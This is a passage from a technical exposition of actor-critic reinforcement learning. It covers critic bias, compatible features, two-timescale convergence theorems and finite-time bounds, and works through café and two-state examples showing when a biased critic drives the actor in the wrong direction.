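Williams notes that his analysis gives no grounds for preferring one baseline to another, although researchers generally believed that comparing rewards with a running average helped. Bhatnagar and colleagues support using the state value, V(s), because with compatible features it is the baseline that minimises the mean squared error of the combined estimate of Q. The choice of baseline does not change the best weights on those features.

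### The critic as a substitute

A critic can also replace some or all of the sampled return, in which case its errors can change the actor's expected direction.

The simplest actor of Bhatnagar and colleagues multiplies ∇log π by the one-step TD error, r − r̄ + V̂(s′) − V̂(s). V̂(s) depends only on the present state, so it is a baseline. The same critic also supplies V̂(s′), which stands in for everything after the first reward and depends on the action because the action affects the next state.

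Suppose the café's critic overestimates the value of a dirty machine by 1 and is otherwise exact. On a dirty morning, using this estimate as the baseline lowers the TD error by 1 after either action, which leaves the expected update unchanged. Using it as the next state's value raises the TD error only after opening, because descaling leads to a clean machine. This lowers the actor's expected update by 1/6, from 2/3 to 1/2. If the critic had overestimated both states by 1, the errors from the two uses would have cancelled. The crude critic described earlier understates the difference between clean and dirty by 6, so it lowers the expected update by 6 × 1/6 = 1, from 2/3 to −1/3.

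Konda and Tsitsiklis's actor replaces the whole return, even the first reward, with the critic's estimate of Q. Its update also includes a scaling factor that keeps large critic parameters from causing large steps.

| Actor | What multiplies ∇log π | What the critic replaces |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE (Williams) | G − b(s) | Nothing |
| One-step TD actor (Bhatnagar and colleagues) | r − r̄ + V̂(s′) − V̂(s) | Everything after the first reward |
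| Action-value actor (Konda and Tsitsiklis) | Q̂(s,a) | The whole return |

Replacing more of the return with the critic's estimates doesn't necessarily add more bias, because the bias depends on whether the critic's error is orthogonal to ψ. With the projection of Q as its critic, Konda and Tsitsiklis's actor uses no sampled reward in its own update and still follows the exact gradient. The one-step actor uses one real reward but can still move in the wrong direction, as it does with the crude critic.

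Konda and Tsitsiklis note that in episodic tasks, their method would come close to REINFORCE if the learner reset the critic's parameters at the start of each episode.

Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that using TD errors instead of action-value estimates in the actor may reduce variance. They compared their four algorithms with Konda and Tsitsiklis's on randomly generated decision problems, including one family with 30 states and another with 100. They report that Konda and Tsitsiklis's algorithm earned much smaller average rewards. The comparison does not isolate the cause of this difference, because the algorithms also differ in what their critics estimate.

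### Why compatible features do not suffice when the critic bootstraps

The exactness result requires the critic to converge to the projection of Q. Sutton and colleagues ensure this by training f towards an unbiased estimate of Q, such as the sampled return. Konda and Tsitsiklis use TD(1), whose fixed point satisfies ⟨φⱼ,Q̂⟩ = ⟨φⱼ,Q⟩ for every critic feature φⱼ. The error Q̂ − Q is then orthogonal to all the features, and therefore to ψ when the features are compatible.

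For λ below 1, the critic's target includes its own estimates, and its fixed point generally differs from the one at λ = 1. The difference can be large if the critic has only the features ψ. These average to zero in every state, so the critic's expected estimate at the next state is zero whatever that state is. The critic therefore cannot represent that one state is better than another, which bootstrapping needs in order to pass information about later rewards back to earlier actions.

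With these features, Konda and Tsitsiklis's equations for the fixed point simplify, and the actor's expected update becomes

F(θ) = Σₖ λᵏ ⟨Rₖ,ψ⟩, k = 0, 1, 2, …

where Rₖ(s,a) is the expected reward k steps after taking action a in state s. The true gradient is the same sum with every λᵏ replaced by 1. So λ, which a designer may have chosen only to speed up learning, works like a discount factor on the consequences of each action.

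In the café, the features are compatible at every λ, but the sum, −1/3 + 3λ/(2 + λ), equals the true slope of 2/3 only at λ = 1. It is about 0.60 at λ = 0.9 and about 0.27 at λ = 0.5. It reaches zero at λ = ¼, and below that the actor learns to descale less often. At λ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the update is −1/3, the same as with the crude critic.

The remedy mentioned earlier, giving the critic extra features, works completely here. Suppose the critic gets one extra feature, equal to 1 when the machine is clean and 0 otherwise. TD(0) then settles at estimates of (6, −2, 2) for the three state–action pairs, which differ from the true action values of (4, −4, 0) only by a constant. The constant acts like a baseline, so it does not affect the actor's expected update, which is 2/3 again. The added feature depends only on the state. Konda and Tsitsiklis remark, citing Konda's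 thesis, that beyond ψ there is little benefit in extra features that depend on the action.

In most large problems, no practical set of features can represent Q exactly, even up to a constant, so some error remains when λ is below 1, though it shrinks as λ approaches 1. Konda and Tsitsiklis still expected critics with λ below 1 to perform better in practice than TD(1), because their parameters vary much less from sample to sample. They cite Marbach's experiments with actor-only methods, in which a similar forgetting factor greatly sped up convergence with very little loss of performance.

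## Two timescales and what the convergence theorems prove

The critic's convergence results assume a fixed policy, but in an actor-critic learner the actor and critic learn from the same experience, so the critic's evaluation is always slightly behind the current policy. The usual solution is to make the actor's steps shrink faster than the critic's. Borkar developed the general theory of such two-timescale methods in the 1990s, and Borkar and Konda (1997) applied it to actor-critic learners that store a separate value for every state. Konda and Tsitsiklis extended the analysis to critics that use features.

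### The step-size conditions

Let αₜ be the critic's step size at step t and βₜ the actor's. Konda and Tsitsiklis require the designer to fix both sequences in advance. Neither may ever increase, and they must satisfy

Σ αₜ = Σ βₜ = ∞

Σ αₜ² < ∞, Σ βₜ² < ∞

Σ (βₜ/αₜ)ᵈ < ∞ for some d > 0

For example, αₜ = (1 + t)^(−2/3) and βₜ = 1/(1 + t) meet all of these conditions. The ratio βₜ/αₜ is (1 + t)^(−1/3), and its fourth powers have a finite sum.

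Because the step sizes have infinite sums, the parameters can move any distance. If the actor's step sizes were 1/(1 + t)², they would add up to only about 1.64, and the actor could stop short of a good policy.

The finite sums of squares limit the cumulative effect of noise. If the noise in each actor update has variance σ², it adds a total variance of σ² Σ βₜ² to θ. With βₜ = 1/(1 + t), the steps after the first thousand together add only about 0.001σ², so late noise moves the actor very little.

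The condition on the ratio makes the actor increasingly slow relative to the critic. Bhatnagar and colleagues use a slightly weaker condition, requiring only that βₜ/αₜ goes to zero. Step sizes of 1/t for the critic and 1/(t log t) for the actor meet this condition but not Konda and Tsitsiklis's. Bhatnagar and colleagues also give the average-reward estimate r̄ a step size proportional to the critic's, and remark that it may be better to make r̄ faster still.

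The café example used constant step sizes, 0.1 for the critic and 0.01 for the actor. These violate the conditions on the squares and on the ratio, so the theorems below do not cover the example.

### Why the actor follows F(θ)

Bhatnagar and colleagues set out the general argument for a fast variable x and a slow variable y:

x ← x + αₜ [f(x,y) + noise]

y ← y + βₜ [g(x,y) + noise]

In an actor-critic learner, x stands for the critic's parameters together with r̄, and y is θ.

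The actor is almost stationary on the critic's timescale. The actor's step size is αₜ × (βₜ/αₜ), so on the critic's clock, which advances by αₜ at each step, the actor's speed is proportional to βₜ/αₜ, which goes to zero. With the example step sizes, after a million steps the critic's clock takes another 10,000 steps to advance by one unit, and the actor's step sizes over those steps add up to only 0.01.

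The critic therefore has time to approach its fixed point for the current policy, but it lags a little because the fixed point moves when the policy does. Suppose the café's critic stores a single number, the difference in value between a clean machine and a dirty one, and that r̄ is exact. If the owner descales on a proportion p of dirty mornings, the true difference is (8 + 2p)/(1 + p), which is 6 at p = ½ and falls as p rises. At p = ½ the actor's expected step lowers the true difference by (4/9)βₜ, while the critic's expected step closes a fraction αₜ/3 of the gap between its number and the true difference. The gap therefore settles at about (4/3)(βₜ/αₜ), which shrinks to zero if βₜ/αₜ does. With step sizes of 0.1 for the critic and 0.01 for the actor, the gap is about 0.13, which adds about 0.02 to the actor's expected update of 0.67.

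Konda and Tsitsiklis prove this tracking result for linear critics in general. With probability 1, the critic's parameters remain bounded and their distance from the fixed point for the current θ goes to zero, even if the policy never settles. The proof requires the actor's steps to stay moderate whatever the critic's estimates are, and the scaling factor in their actor ensures this.

To the actor, the critic looks as if it has already settled. One can then replace the critic's parameters in the actor's expected update with their fixed point, which gives a function of θ alone, F(θ). On a clock that advances by βₜ at each step, the actor's path comes closer and closer to a solution of

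dθ/dτ = F(θ)

The difference e(θ) = F(θ) − ∇J(θ) is the critic bias.

The noise has two sources, and both average out. One is random draws, such as the coin toss on a dirty morning. Given what has happened so far, these draws have zero average effect, and their accumulated effect converges because the squared step sizes have a finite sum. The other is the order in which states arrive, since today's state influences tomorrow's. Konda and Tsitsiklis assume that the influence of the chain's starting state decays at a geometric rate. Over a long enough stretch, the learner then sees states in nearly their long-run proportions while θ hardly moves.

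Bhatnagar and colleagues' general two-timescale theorem shows that both variables converge if every solution of the slow equation ends at the same equilibrium. Few actor-critic learners meet this condition, because J can have several peaks. Convergence proofs for actor-critic learners therefore need a further argument about where following F leads.

### Konda and Tsitsiklis's theorem

Under their assumptions, Konda and Tsitsiklis prove two statements, each of which holds with probability 1:

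- With a TD(1) critic, lim inf |∇J(θₜ)| = 0.
- For every ε > 0 there is a λ close enough to 1 that, with a TD(λ) critic, lim inf |∇J(θₜ)| < ε.

The lower limit (lim inf) of a sequence is the smallest value that the sequence keeps returning to or approaching. The sequence 1, ½, 1, ¼, 1, ⅛, … has a lower limit of zero, although every other term is 1. The theorem therefore guarantees that the actor repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to a stationary point, but not that the gradient stays small or that θ converges.

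In the second statement, for each accuracy ε the designer picks, some λ achieves it. If the designer picks λ = 0.9 first, the theorem gives no numerical accuracy, because the accuracy depends on a constant that is generally unknown.

This constant appears in a lemma about the critic bias:

|e(θ)| ≤ C(1 − λ) for every θ

where C depends on neither λ nor θ. At λ = 1 the bias is zero, because the features are compatible. For λ below 1, the critic's fixed point solves a set of linear equations. Their coefficients differ from those at λ = 1 by a sum that measures how strongly the features at one step are correlated with the features at later steps:

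(1 − λ) Σₖ λᵏ × (correlation k + 1 steps apart), k = 0, 1, 2, …

Because the chain mixes, the correlations shrink at least as fast as ρᵏ for some ρ below 1, and the sum is at most a constant times (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ). A small change in the coefficients causes a small change in the solution, so the critic's parameters and the actor's expected update also change by at most C(1 − λ) for some constant C. If the chain mixes slowly, ρ is close to 1 and C can be large.

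In the café, a critic with only compatible features gives a bias of −2(1 − λ)/(2 + λ) under the coin-tossing policy. The size of this bias never exceeds 1 − λ. Calculating the bias for every other probability of descaling shows that C = 1.1 is enough for all of them.

The proof of the theorem then checks whether J keeps rising. To first order, a step along F(θ) changes J in proportion to

∇J · F = |∇J|² + ∇J · e

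In the worst case e points directly against the gradient, which leaves at least |∇J|² − C(1 − λ)|∇J|. Konda and Tsitsiklis divide the learning process into blocks in which the actor's step sizes add up to about a fixed amount T. With their signs turned round for rewards, and leaving out the positive scaling factor, the inequality for each block is

J(end) ≥ J(start) + Σ βₜ ( |∇J|² − C(1 − λ)|∇J| ) − δ

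where δ collects the noise and the curvature of J, and goes to zero from block to block.

Suppose the gradient stayed above some ε that is larger than C(1 − λ). Each late block would then raise J by nearly Tε(ε − C(1 − λ)) or more, and J would grow without bound, which is impossible because an average reward cannot exceed the largest reward. The gradient must therefore fall below ε again and again.

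For the café at λ = 0.9, C(1 − λ) is 0.11. At θ = 0, where the slope is 0.67, the inequality guarantees that J rises at a rate of at least 0.37 on the actor's clock, and the true rate is 0.40. At λ = 0.3, C(1 − λ) is 0.77, so the inequality guarantees nothing at θ = 0, although the actor's expected update there is still slightly positive (0.06). The bound allows for bias in the worst direction, and the café's bias is always less harmful than that when λ is above ¼.

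For λ = 1, this argument supports the claim that the whole learner climbs J, because J rises along the actor's average path once the critic has settled. For λ below 1, it does so only where the gradient is larger than C(1 − λ). Where the gradient is smaller, J may fall, and the theorem allows θ to move in and out of this region forever. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee a good policy, since the gradient in the café example vanishes as the owner gives up descaling.

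### Convergence to a neighbourhood of a local maximum

Konda and Tsitsiklis control the bias by raising λ. Bhatnagar and colleagues study learners that do not have this option. Their critic uses TD(0) and their simplest actor uses the one-step TD error, so both parts bootstrap. They describe their convergence proof as the first for an actor that bootstraps. For the simplest of their four algorithms, they prove the following:

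For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if |e(θ)| stays below δ for the policies the learner visits, θₜ converges with probability 1 to the set of points within ε of a local maximum of J.

The proof compares the biased path, dθ/dτ = ∇J + e, with the exact gradient path, dθ/dτ = ∇J. If both start at the same point, they separate by at most a multiple of δ over a fixed time. The difference between the learner's actual path and the biased one becomes arbitrarily small. So the learner's path consists of long stretches, each close to some exact gradient path. By a known lemma, such a path ends up near the set that attracts the exact paths, provided the deviations are small enough.

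This conclusion is stronger than Konda and Tsitsiklis's in one respect, because θₜ itself approaches the neighbourhood and stays there. The assumption is also stronger, because nothing in the algorithm makes the bias small. The bias depends on the critic's features, and the theorem gives no threshold for how good they must be, since δ depends on the shape of J. Suppose that J is −mθ²/2 near a peak, so its gradient is −mθ, and that the bias is a constant b. The actor comes to rest where b − mθ = 0, which is b/m from the peak. If the peak is ten times flatter, the same bias leaves the actor ten times as far from it.

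The lemma also requires every exact gradient path to end in the attracting set. A path that starts at a minimum or a saddle point stays there, and Bhatnagar and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm could in principle get trapped at an unstable equilibrium. They cite results showing that noise in sufficiently many directions prevents this, and expect the randomness of learning to be enough in most cases.

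Their algorithm also keeps θ in a bounded region by projecting it back whenever an update would take it outside. They could not prove that θ stays bounded without this projection. If the critic stores a separate value for every state, J serves as a Lyapunov function and the proof does not need the projection. With limited features, they say, it is hard to find a Lyapunov function or to describe the points where the actor can settle. In their experiments, θ stayed bounded without the projection.

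The same theorem holds for the other three algorithms, which follow the natural gradient. Two of them estimate the inverse of the matrix ⟨ψᵢ,ψⱼ⟩, and for these the proof assumes that the inverse stays bounded, because it multiplies the bias as well as the gradient. In the café example, the inverse is 6 under the coin-tossing policy and about 200 when the owner descales on 99% of dirty mornings.

### The assumptions that carry the weight

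All these results assume a linear critic that learns from the states the current policy visits. Otherwise, the critic might have no fixed point to track. Konda and Tsitsiklis's version needs further conditions to hold with the same constants for every θ.

Under every policy in the family, the influence of the chain's starting state must fade at least as fast as some fixed rate. Konda and Tsitsiklis call this one of their most restrictive assumptions, and check it for a problem in inventory control. A manager orders stock up to a random level centred on a number that θ sets between 0 and a fixed maximum. Whatever θ is, the manager soon sells off a large surplus or orders enough to clear a large backlog, so the stock keeps returning to a moderate range. They also assume that very large demands are exponentially rare. The assumption about the fixed rate would fail if the family included a policy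 of never ordering, because the backlog would grow without limit under that policy.

Konda and Tsitsiklis also require the critic's features to stay clearly distinct from one another and from a constant under every policy. The café's softmax policy violates this condition. Once the owner descales on nearly all dirty mornings, the policy's compatible feature is close to zero on nearly all days. Rescaling the feature to compensate would violate another assumption, because the feature would become unbounded on the rare days when the café opens with a dirty machine.

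Keeping the probability of descaling between 5% and 95% and rescaling the feature, which then stays bounded, repairs the example. The best available policy then earns 4.92 a day instead of 5. Confining θ, as Bhatnagar and colleagues do, has a similar effect. In this example, the theorems cover a learner that always keeps some randomness, so it cannot reach the best policy, which has none.

### Finite-time bounds and the error floor

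The theorems so far describe where learning ends up if it continues forever. Later work bounds how much experience a learner needs to reach a given accuracy ε, and *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2026) summarises the results. Wu and colleagues (2020) showed that a two-timescale learner gets within ε of a stationary point after a number of samples proportional to ε^(−2.5), apart from logarithmic factors. Halving ε then requires about 5.7 times as much experience. For a two-timescale learner that uses the natural gradient, Khodadadian and colleagues (2023) obtained ε^(−6), so halving ε requires 64 times as much.

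More experience reduces noise and the critic's lag, but not the critic bias e(θ). Where F(θ) is zero, the gradient of J equals −e(θ), so a learner that settles at such a point still has a gradient as large as the bias there. Unless the features remove the bias, a correct bound on the gradient must therefore include an error term that does not shrink with time.

Panda and Bhatnagar's own theorem, from September 2026, contains such an error floor. It bounds the distance between θ and the best parameters θ* for the one-step TD actor with a linear critic. Earlier work had bounded the learner's error in expectation or after a given number of steps. This theorem gives a probability that θ enters a region around θ* by step n₀ and stays there. Panda and Bhatnagar believe it is the first such bound for two-timescale actor-critic learning. Chandak and Borkar (2026) had derived a similar all-time bound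 for TD(0) alone.

For actor step sizes proportional to 1/(1 + t) and critic step sizes proportional to 1/√(1 + t), the headline result is that, with probability at least 1 − ε₁ − ε₂,

|θₖ − θ*| = O( n₀^(3/4)/(k√ε₂) + (log(1/ε₁)/n₀)^(1/4) + n₀^(−1/4) ) for all k ≥ n₀

The first term is the remaining effect of the learner's position at step n₀, and it fades as k grows. The other two terms depend on n₀, and halving them takes 16 times as much experience. The critic's step sizes fall just outside the classical conditions, because their squares shrink like 1/(1 + t) and so have an infinite sum. The derivation in the appendix gives 1/ε₂ in the first term, a weaker bound than the stated 1/√ε₂.

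Panda and Bhatnagar obtain this formula by "ignoring the approximation error". Their full theorem has a further term, C₁√ε_app, where ε_app is an upper limit on the difference between the critic's settled estimate and the true value in any state under any policy. This term is a floor that depends on neither k nor n₀. Because of the square root, halving the floor requires cutting ε_app to a quarter of its value.

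ε_app can overstate the harm the critic does. A critic that overestimates every state's value by the same large amount has a large ε_app but still gives the actor an unbiased direction.

The theorem has another term that doesn't shrink over time. Panda and Bhatnagar assume that after τ steps the chain's distance from its long-run distribution is at most bκ^τ, for some κ below 1, and the extra term is proportional to √(bκ). The headline result also omits this term, by assuming that b is no larger than ε_app. That assumption fails in the café under the coin-tossing policy. The chain is in its starting state at τ = 0, so b must be at least 2/3, but ε_app is zero because a critic with one number per state can represent the values exactly. Konda and Tsitsiklis show that correlations between successive states average out as the step sizes shrink, so the extra term probably reflects the method of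 proof more than a real limit on learning.

The theorem also requires J to be strongly concave, which means it curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount and so has a single peak. The café's J curves downwards in θ only when the owner descales on more than a third of dirty mornings. Two more conditions limit the size of the rewards and the policy's sensitivity to θ relative to the curvature of J.

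Panda and Bhatnagar tested the algorithm on three standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, crossing a frozen lake and playing blackjack. In each task, the distance to θ* decreased smoothly over ten runs. These tasks have no formula for θ*, so they estimated it by running the same algorithm for much longer and averaging the results. This test can show that the learner settles, but it cannot reveal an error floor, because if the learner settled at a biased point, the estimate of θ* would be that same point.

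### One timescale, or the reverse order

Separate timescales make the proofs easier, but they aren't always necessary. Di Castro and Meir (2009) proved that an actor and critic sharing one timescale can converge to a neighbourhood of a local maximum. They had to analyse the two as one system, because the critic no longer gets close to its fixed point before the policy changes, and F(θ) no longer describes the actor's path.

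Sharing a timescale does not change the possible resting points, because both expected updates are zero only when the critic is at its fixed point for θ and F(θ) is zero. It therefore does not remove the critic bias, but it can make a resting point unstable. Suppose an artificial learner has one actor parameter, θ, and one critic parameter, v, with expected updates β(2θ − 3v) for the actor and α(θ − v) for the critic. If the critic keeps up, v equals θ, the actor's update is −βθ, and θ goes to zero. If α and β are equal, the critic's correction arrives too late, and with small steps the two parameters spiral outwards. The resting point is unstable whenever β is more than half of α.

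Where a shared timescale works, the learner can learn from less experience, because the actor doesn't have to move ever more slowly than the critic. According to Panda and Bhatnagar, Chen and Zhao (2023) proved a rate of ε^(−2) for a single-timescale learner, again apart from logarithmic factors. Halving ε takes four times as much experience at this rate, compared with 5.7 times for Wu and colleagues' two-timescale learner. Luo and Li (2023) obtained the same ε^(−2) rate for a decentralised version.

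Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2023) reversed the timescales, so that the actor updates faster than the critic. They called the method critic-actor and introduced it for discounted costs, with a separate entry for every state. The usual order resembles policy iteration, because the critic evaluates each policy almost completely before the actor changes it much. With the reverse order, the critic's values stay almost fixed while the actor adapts to them almost completely, choosing in each state the action with the highest reward plus estimated later value. The critic then takes a small step towards the values that these choices give. This resembles value iteration, which repeatedly replaces each state's value with that of the best action according to the current estimates.

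In the café, suppose again that the critic stores only the difference in value between a clean machine and a dirty one, that r̄ is exact, and that the probability of descaling stays between 5% and 95%. The actor's expected update raises that probability when the critic's number is above 2 and lowers it when the number is below 2. If the number starts at 0, a fast actor soon reduces descaling to 5% of dirty mornings. Under that policy the critic's target is about 7.7, so its number slowly rises. When it passes 2, the actor switches to descaling on 95% of dirty mornings. The target drops to about 5.1, which is still above 2, so the actor doesn't switch back.

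The 5% minimum is essential here. If the fast actor could stop descaling altogether, the machine would never be clean again, and the critic would have no experience with which to correct its initial estimate.

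## What the actor follows when the critic is biased

Once the critic keeps up with the policy, the actor's average path depends only on F(θ), the gradient of J plus the critic bias e(θ). The convergence theorems either bound this bias or assume it is small. Bhatnagar and colleagues also derive an exact formula for the bias that shows where it comes from. Based on this formula, they once claimed that a biased actor performs gradient ascent on a function other than J.

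### An exact formula for the bias

The formula applies to the one-step TD actor. Let V̂(s) be the settled critic's estimate for state s, which depends on θ because the critic's fixed point moves with the policy. The average target of the critic's updates in state s is

V̄(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) − J + Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V̂(s′) ]

and the difference Δ(s) = V̄(s) − V̂(s) is the expected TD error in that state. A critic with limited features usually cannot make Δ(s) zero in every state.

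The actor multiplies the TD error by ∇log π. The estimate for the present state acts as a baseline and drops out of the average, which leaves

F(θ) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) [ r(s,a) − J + Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V̂(s′) ]

The bracket is the same as in V̄(s), so the product rule gives

∇V̄(s) = Σₐ ∇π(a|s) [ r(s,a) − J + Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V̂(s′) ] − ∇J + Σₛ′ P(s,s′) ∇V̂(s′)

Now average both sides over states with weights d(s). The first term on the right becomes F(θ). Over a long run the next state has the same distribution as the present one, so the last term becomes Σₛ d(s) ∇V̂(s). Rearranging gives the result that Bhatnagar and colleagues call Lemma 4:

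F(θ) = ∇J(θ) + Σₛ d(s) [ ∇V̄(s) − ∇V̂(s) ]

The sum on the right is e(θ). Bhatnagar and colleagues remark that the true values V(s) do not appear in it.

They also show that Σₛ d(s) Δ(s) = 0 under every policy, because the average reward minus J is zero and the critic's estimates cancel. The derivative of this sum is therefore zero as well, and the product rule turns Lemma 4 into

e(θ) = −Σₛ ∇d(s) Δ(s)

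In this form, the bias depends on the critic's remaining TD errors and on how changing the policy changes the time spent in each state. If actions did not affect the next state, ∇d(s) would be zero and no error in the critic could bias the actor. When actions do affect the next state, a positive Δ(s) means that the critic's estimate for s is below its own target, and the bias makes the actor visit s less than it would if it followed the true gradient.

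In the café, the crude critic with one number for both states has an expected TD error of 10 − 4 = 6 on clean mornings and 1 − 4 = −3 on dirty ones. A small increase in θ raises the share of clean mornings at a rate of 1/9 and lowers the share of dirty ones at the same rate. The bias is therefore −(6/9 + 3/9) = −1, which equals the actor's expected update of −1/3 minus the true slope of 2/3.

### The performance function of 2007

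In a manuscript dated 24 May 2007, Bhatnagar and colleagues gave Lemma 4 an ambitious interpretation. They stated that all four of their algorithms converge to a local maximum of a "performance function", which combines the average reward with a measure of the TD error caused by limited features. The gradient of this function was supposed to be F(θ). While looking for a Lyapunov function, they wrote it as J minus an integral:

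W(θ) = J(θ) − ∫ Σₛ (∂d(s)/∂θ) Δ(s) dθ

The integrand, including its minus sign, is e(θ), so differentiating W would give ∇J + e, which is F. The manuscript treats the remaining difficulty as computational, because d(s) depends on θ in a complicated way and the integral is hard to solve.

The more basic difficulty is that the integral may not define a function. If θ is a single number, there is only one way to integrate from a starting point to θ, so W exists. If θ has two or more entries, there are many paths, and W(θ) has a definite value only if the integral is the same along all of them. This requires F to be the gradient of some function, which is what the formula for W was meant to establish. For a smooth F, the cross-derivatives must be equal, a condition that the TD critic on the three-day rota did not meet.

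*Automatica* received the paper in May 2007 and a revised version in January 2009, and accepted it that July. Bhatnagar and colleagues' technical report of June 2009 keeps Lemma 4 but no longer mentions a performance function or the integral, and it says that a suitable W "appears difficult to obtain". In the 2007 convergence theorem, the learner converges to the stable resting points of F, described as local maxima of W, whereas in the 2009 version it converges to a neighbourhood of the local maxima of J, provided that the bias is small enough.

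The later proof does not require F to be an ascent direction for any objective. This is a sound fix, but it does not establish what the actor does when the critic's bias is large.

### An actor that lowers J everywhere

A small example shows how badly the 2007 interpretation can fail. A learner moves between two states, A and B. In A it can stay, which earns 1, or go to B, which earns 0. In B it can stay, which earns 3, or return to A, which earns 4. The actor has a separate parameter for each state, θ₁ for A and θ₂ for B. It goes from A to B with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ₁) and returns from B to A with probability q = 1/(1 + e^−θ₂).

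Over a long run the learner spends a share p/(p + q) of its time in B, and its average reward is

J = (q + 3p)/(p + q)

J equals 1 plus twice the share of time in B. Going to B gives 1 less reward than staying, and returning gives 1 more, so the differences cancel over a round trip. J is highest, at 3, when the policy always goes to B and never returns (p = 1, q = 0), and lowest, at 1, when it never goes and always returns (p = 0, q = 1).

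Suppose that the critic values A and B alike. Its estimates then cancel from the TD error, and the actor compares only immediate rewards. It makes going less likely, because staying in A pays 1 more, and it makes returning more likely, because returning pays 1 more than staying in B. Its expected update is

F = ( −pq(1 − p)/(p + q), pq(1 − q)/(p + q) )

At p = q = ½ this is (−1/8, 1/8), while the true gradient is (1/4, −1/4). For every p and q,

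F = −((p + q)/2) ∇J

so the actor always moves in exactly the wrong direction. J falls along every path, and the policy approaches the worst one from any starting point.

Yet F is not the gradient of −J or of any other function. At p = q = ½, the first component of F changes with θ₂ at a rate of −1/32, while the second changes with θ₁ at a rate of 1/32. The two rates have opposite signs at every policy.

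The integral for W also shows the failure. If W is zero at p = q = ½, adding up F along any route from there to p = ¼, q = ¾ should give the value of W at the second policy. Lowering p first and then raising q gives about 0.22, but raising q first and then lowering p gives about 0.28. W would need two values at the same policy, so the performance function doesn't exist here. J, by contrast, falls from 2 to 1.5 by either route.

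Like the crude café critic, this one violates the condition on features, but adding a third state fixes this. Suppose each step from A or B has a 1% chance of leading to a state C instead of the action's usual destination, and C leads to A or B with equal probability. The critic has one feature, equal to 1 in C and 0 elsewhere, which meets the condition. It still gives A and B the same value, and both actions are equally likely to lead to C, so the actor still compares immediate rewards. At p = q = ½, the actor's expected update is now (−0.124, 0.124), while the true gradient is (0.244, −0.244). The cross-derivatives are about −0.031 and 0.031, and J still falls along every path.

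The two-state version does not contradict the neighbourhood theorem, which applies only when the bias is small. At p = q = ½ the bias is (−3/8, 3/8), which is larger than the gradient.

### How accurate does the critic need to be?

Now suppose that the critic rates B above A by a constant h. The advantage of going over staying becomes h − 1 in the actor's expected update, and the advantage of returning becomes 1 − h. The expected update is then

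F = (h − 1) ((p + q)/2) ∇J

The actor improves J if h is above 1, does not change if h = 1, and makes J worse if h is below 1. The true difference in value is 1 + 2/(p + q), which is never less than 2 and equals 3 at p = q = ½. With h = 1.1, the critic's estimate there is wrong by almost two thirds, but the actor still moves in the right direction, at a twentieth of the speed it would have with the true difference. With h = 0.9, the estimate is only slightly less accurate, but the actor ends at the worst policy.

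The size of a critic's error is thus a poor predictor of the harm it does. The harm here depends on whether the critic's estimate of the benefit of being in B exceeds the immediate loss of reward from going there. At h = 1 the two are equal, so every policy is a stationary point for the actor, whatever the policy's average reward.

For every h other than 1, the cross-derivatives of F are unequal, so F is not the gradient of any function. An actor with h = 2 still approaches the best policy from every starting point.

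### Changing the rewards

When the critic values both states alike, one could describe the learner as minimising J. F is always a positive multiple of −∇J, so J falls along every path and the actor follows the same curves as gradient descent on J, at a different speed. No observation of the actor's average path under these rewards could contradict this description.

Suppose, however, that the designer lowers both rewards in B by 10, so that staying in B earns −7 and returning earns −6. B is now a bad place to be, and

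J = (q − 7p)/(p + q)

The best policy is to avoid B (p = 0, q = 1), which gives J = 1. Returning still gives 1 more reward than staying, so the actor's expected update is the same as before at every policy. Individual updates differ because the TD error subtracts a different average reward, but this subtraction acts as a baseline and doesn't affect the expected update. The actor therefore moves to the same policy as before, which is now the best one, and J rises throughout.

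A learner that minimised J would have moved towards staying in B, so the actor does not minimise J. The result under the original rewards had already shown that it does not maximise J. A preference for immediate reward predicts both results.

It also predicts that the actor can end up at neither extreme. Suppose the rewards are the original ones, except that going to B earns 1.5 instead of 0. Both moves then give a higher immediate reward than staying, so the actor learns to alternate between A and B. Its average reward is 2.75, compared with 3 for staying in B and 1 for staying in A.

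| Rewards | Policy the actor approaches | Its J | Best J | Worst J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Stay in A, return from B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both rewards in B lowered by 10 | Stay in A, return from B | 1 | 1 | −7 |
| Original, but going to B earns 1.5 | Alternate | 2.75 | 3 | 1 |

This gives a reason to prefer one goal attribution to another even though no function has F as its gradient. The preference for immediate reward also corresponds to a quantity that rises along every path. Under the original rewards, the expected immediate reward is 1 − p in A and 3 + q in B, and the actor increases both. Their sum is a Lyapunov function, like −J, but unlike −J it continues to rise after the change to B's rewards.

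J is itself an average of immediate rewards, Σₛ d(s)R(s), where R(s) is the expected reward in state s. The product rule splits its gradient into two terms. The first, Σₛ d(s)∇R(s), is the effect of choosing actions with higher immediate reward in the states that come up. The second, Σₛ ∇d(s)R(s), is the effect of spending more time in states with higher expected reward. This actor follows only the first term, so it favours immediate reward only when choosing among the actions available in each state.

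In this example, each state has its own parameter, so the actor can satisfy the preference for immediate reward in both states at once. If states share parameters, an update that helps in one state may hurt in another. The outcome then depends on how often each state comes up, so "prefers immediate reward" is an incomplete description.

### What the cross-derivative test can detect

Three of Bhatnagar and colleagues' algorithms follow the natural gradient, which multiplies F by the inverse of the matrix with entries ⟨ψᵢ,ψⱼ⟩. In the two-state example, this matrix is diagonal with diagonal entries d(A)p(1 − p) and d(B)q(1 − q). When the critic values both states equally, the natural-gradient update is (−1, 1) at every policy. This is the gradient of θ₂ − θ₁, so the biased learner now passes the cross-derivative test, although it still approaches the worst policy.

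With an exact critic, the natural-gradient update is (2/(p + q), −2/(p + q)). Its cross-derivatives at p = q = ½ are −½ and ½. Because these differ, the update fails the test for being the gradient of a function, although J rises along every path that follows it.

| Critic | Actor's update | Cross-derivatives equal? | J along the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Ordinary gradient | Yes | Rises |
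| Exact | Natural gradient | No | Rises |
| Values A and B alike | Ordinary gradient | No | Falls |
| Values A and B alike | Natural gradient | Yes | Falls |

All four combinations occur because the test depends on how we measure distance between policies. The exact natural gradient is a gradient of J if we measure distance by the change in the action probabilities, but this form of the test detects only gradients that use the change in θ.

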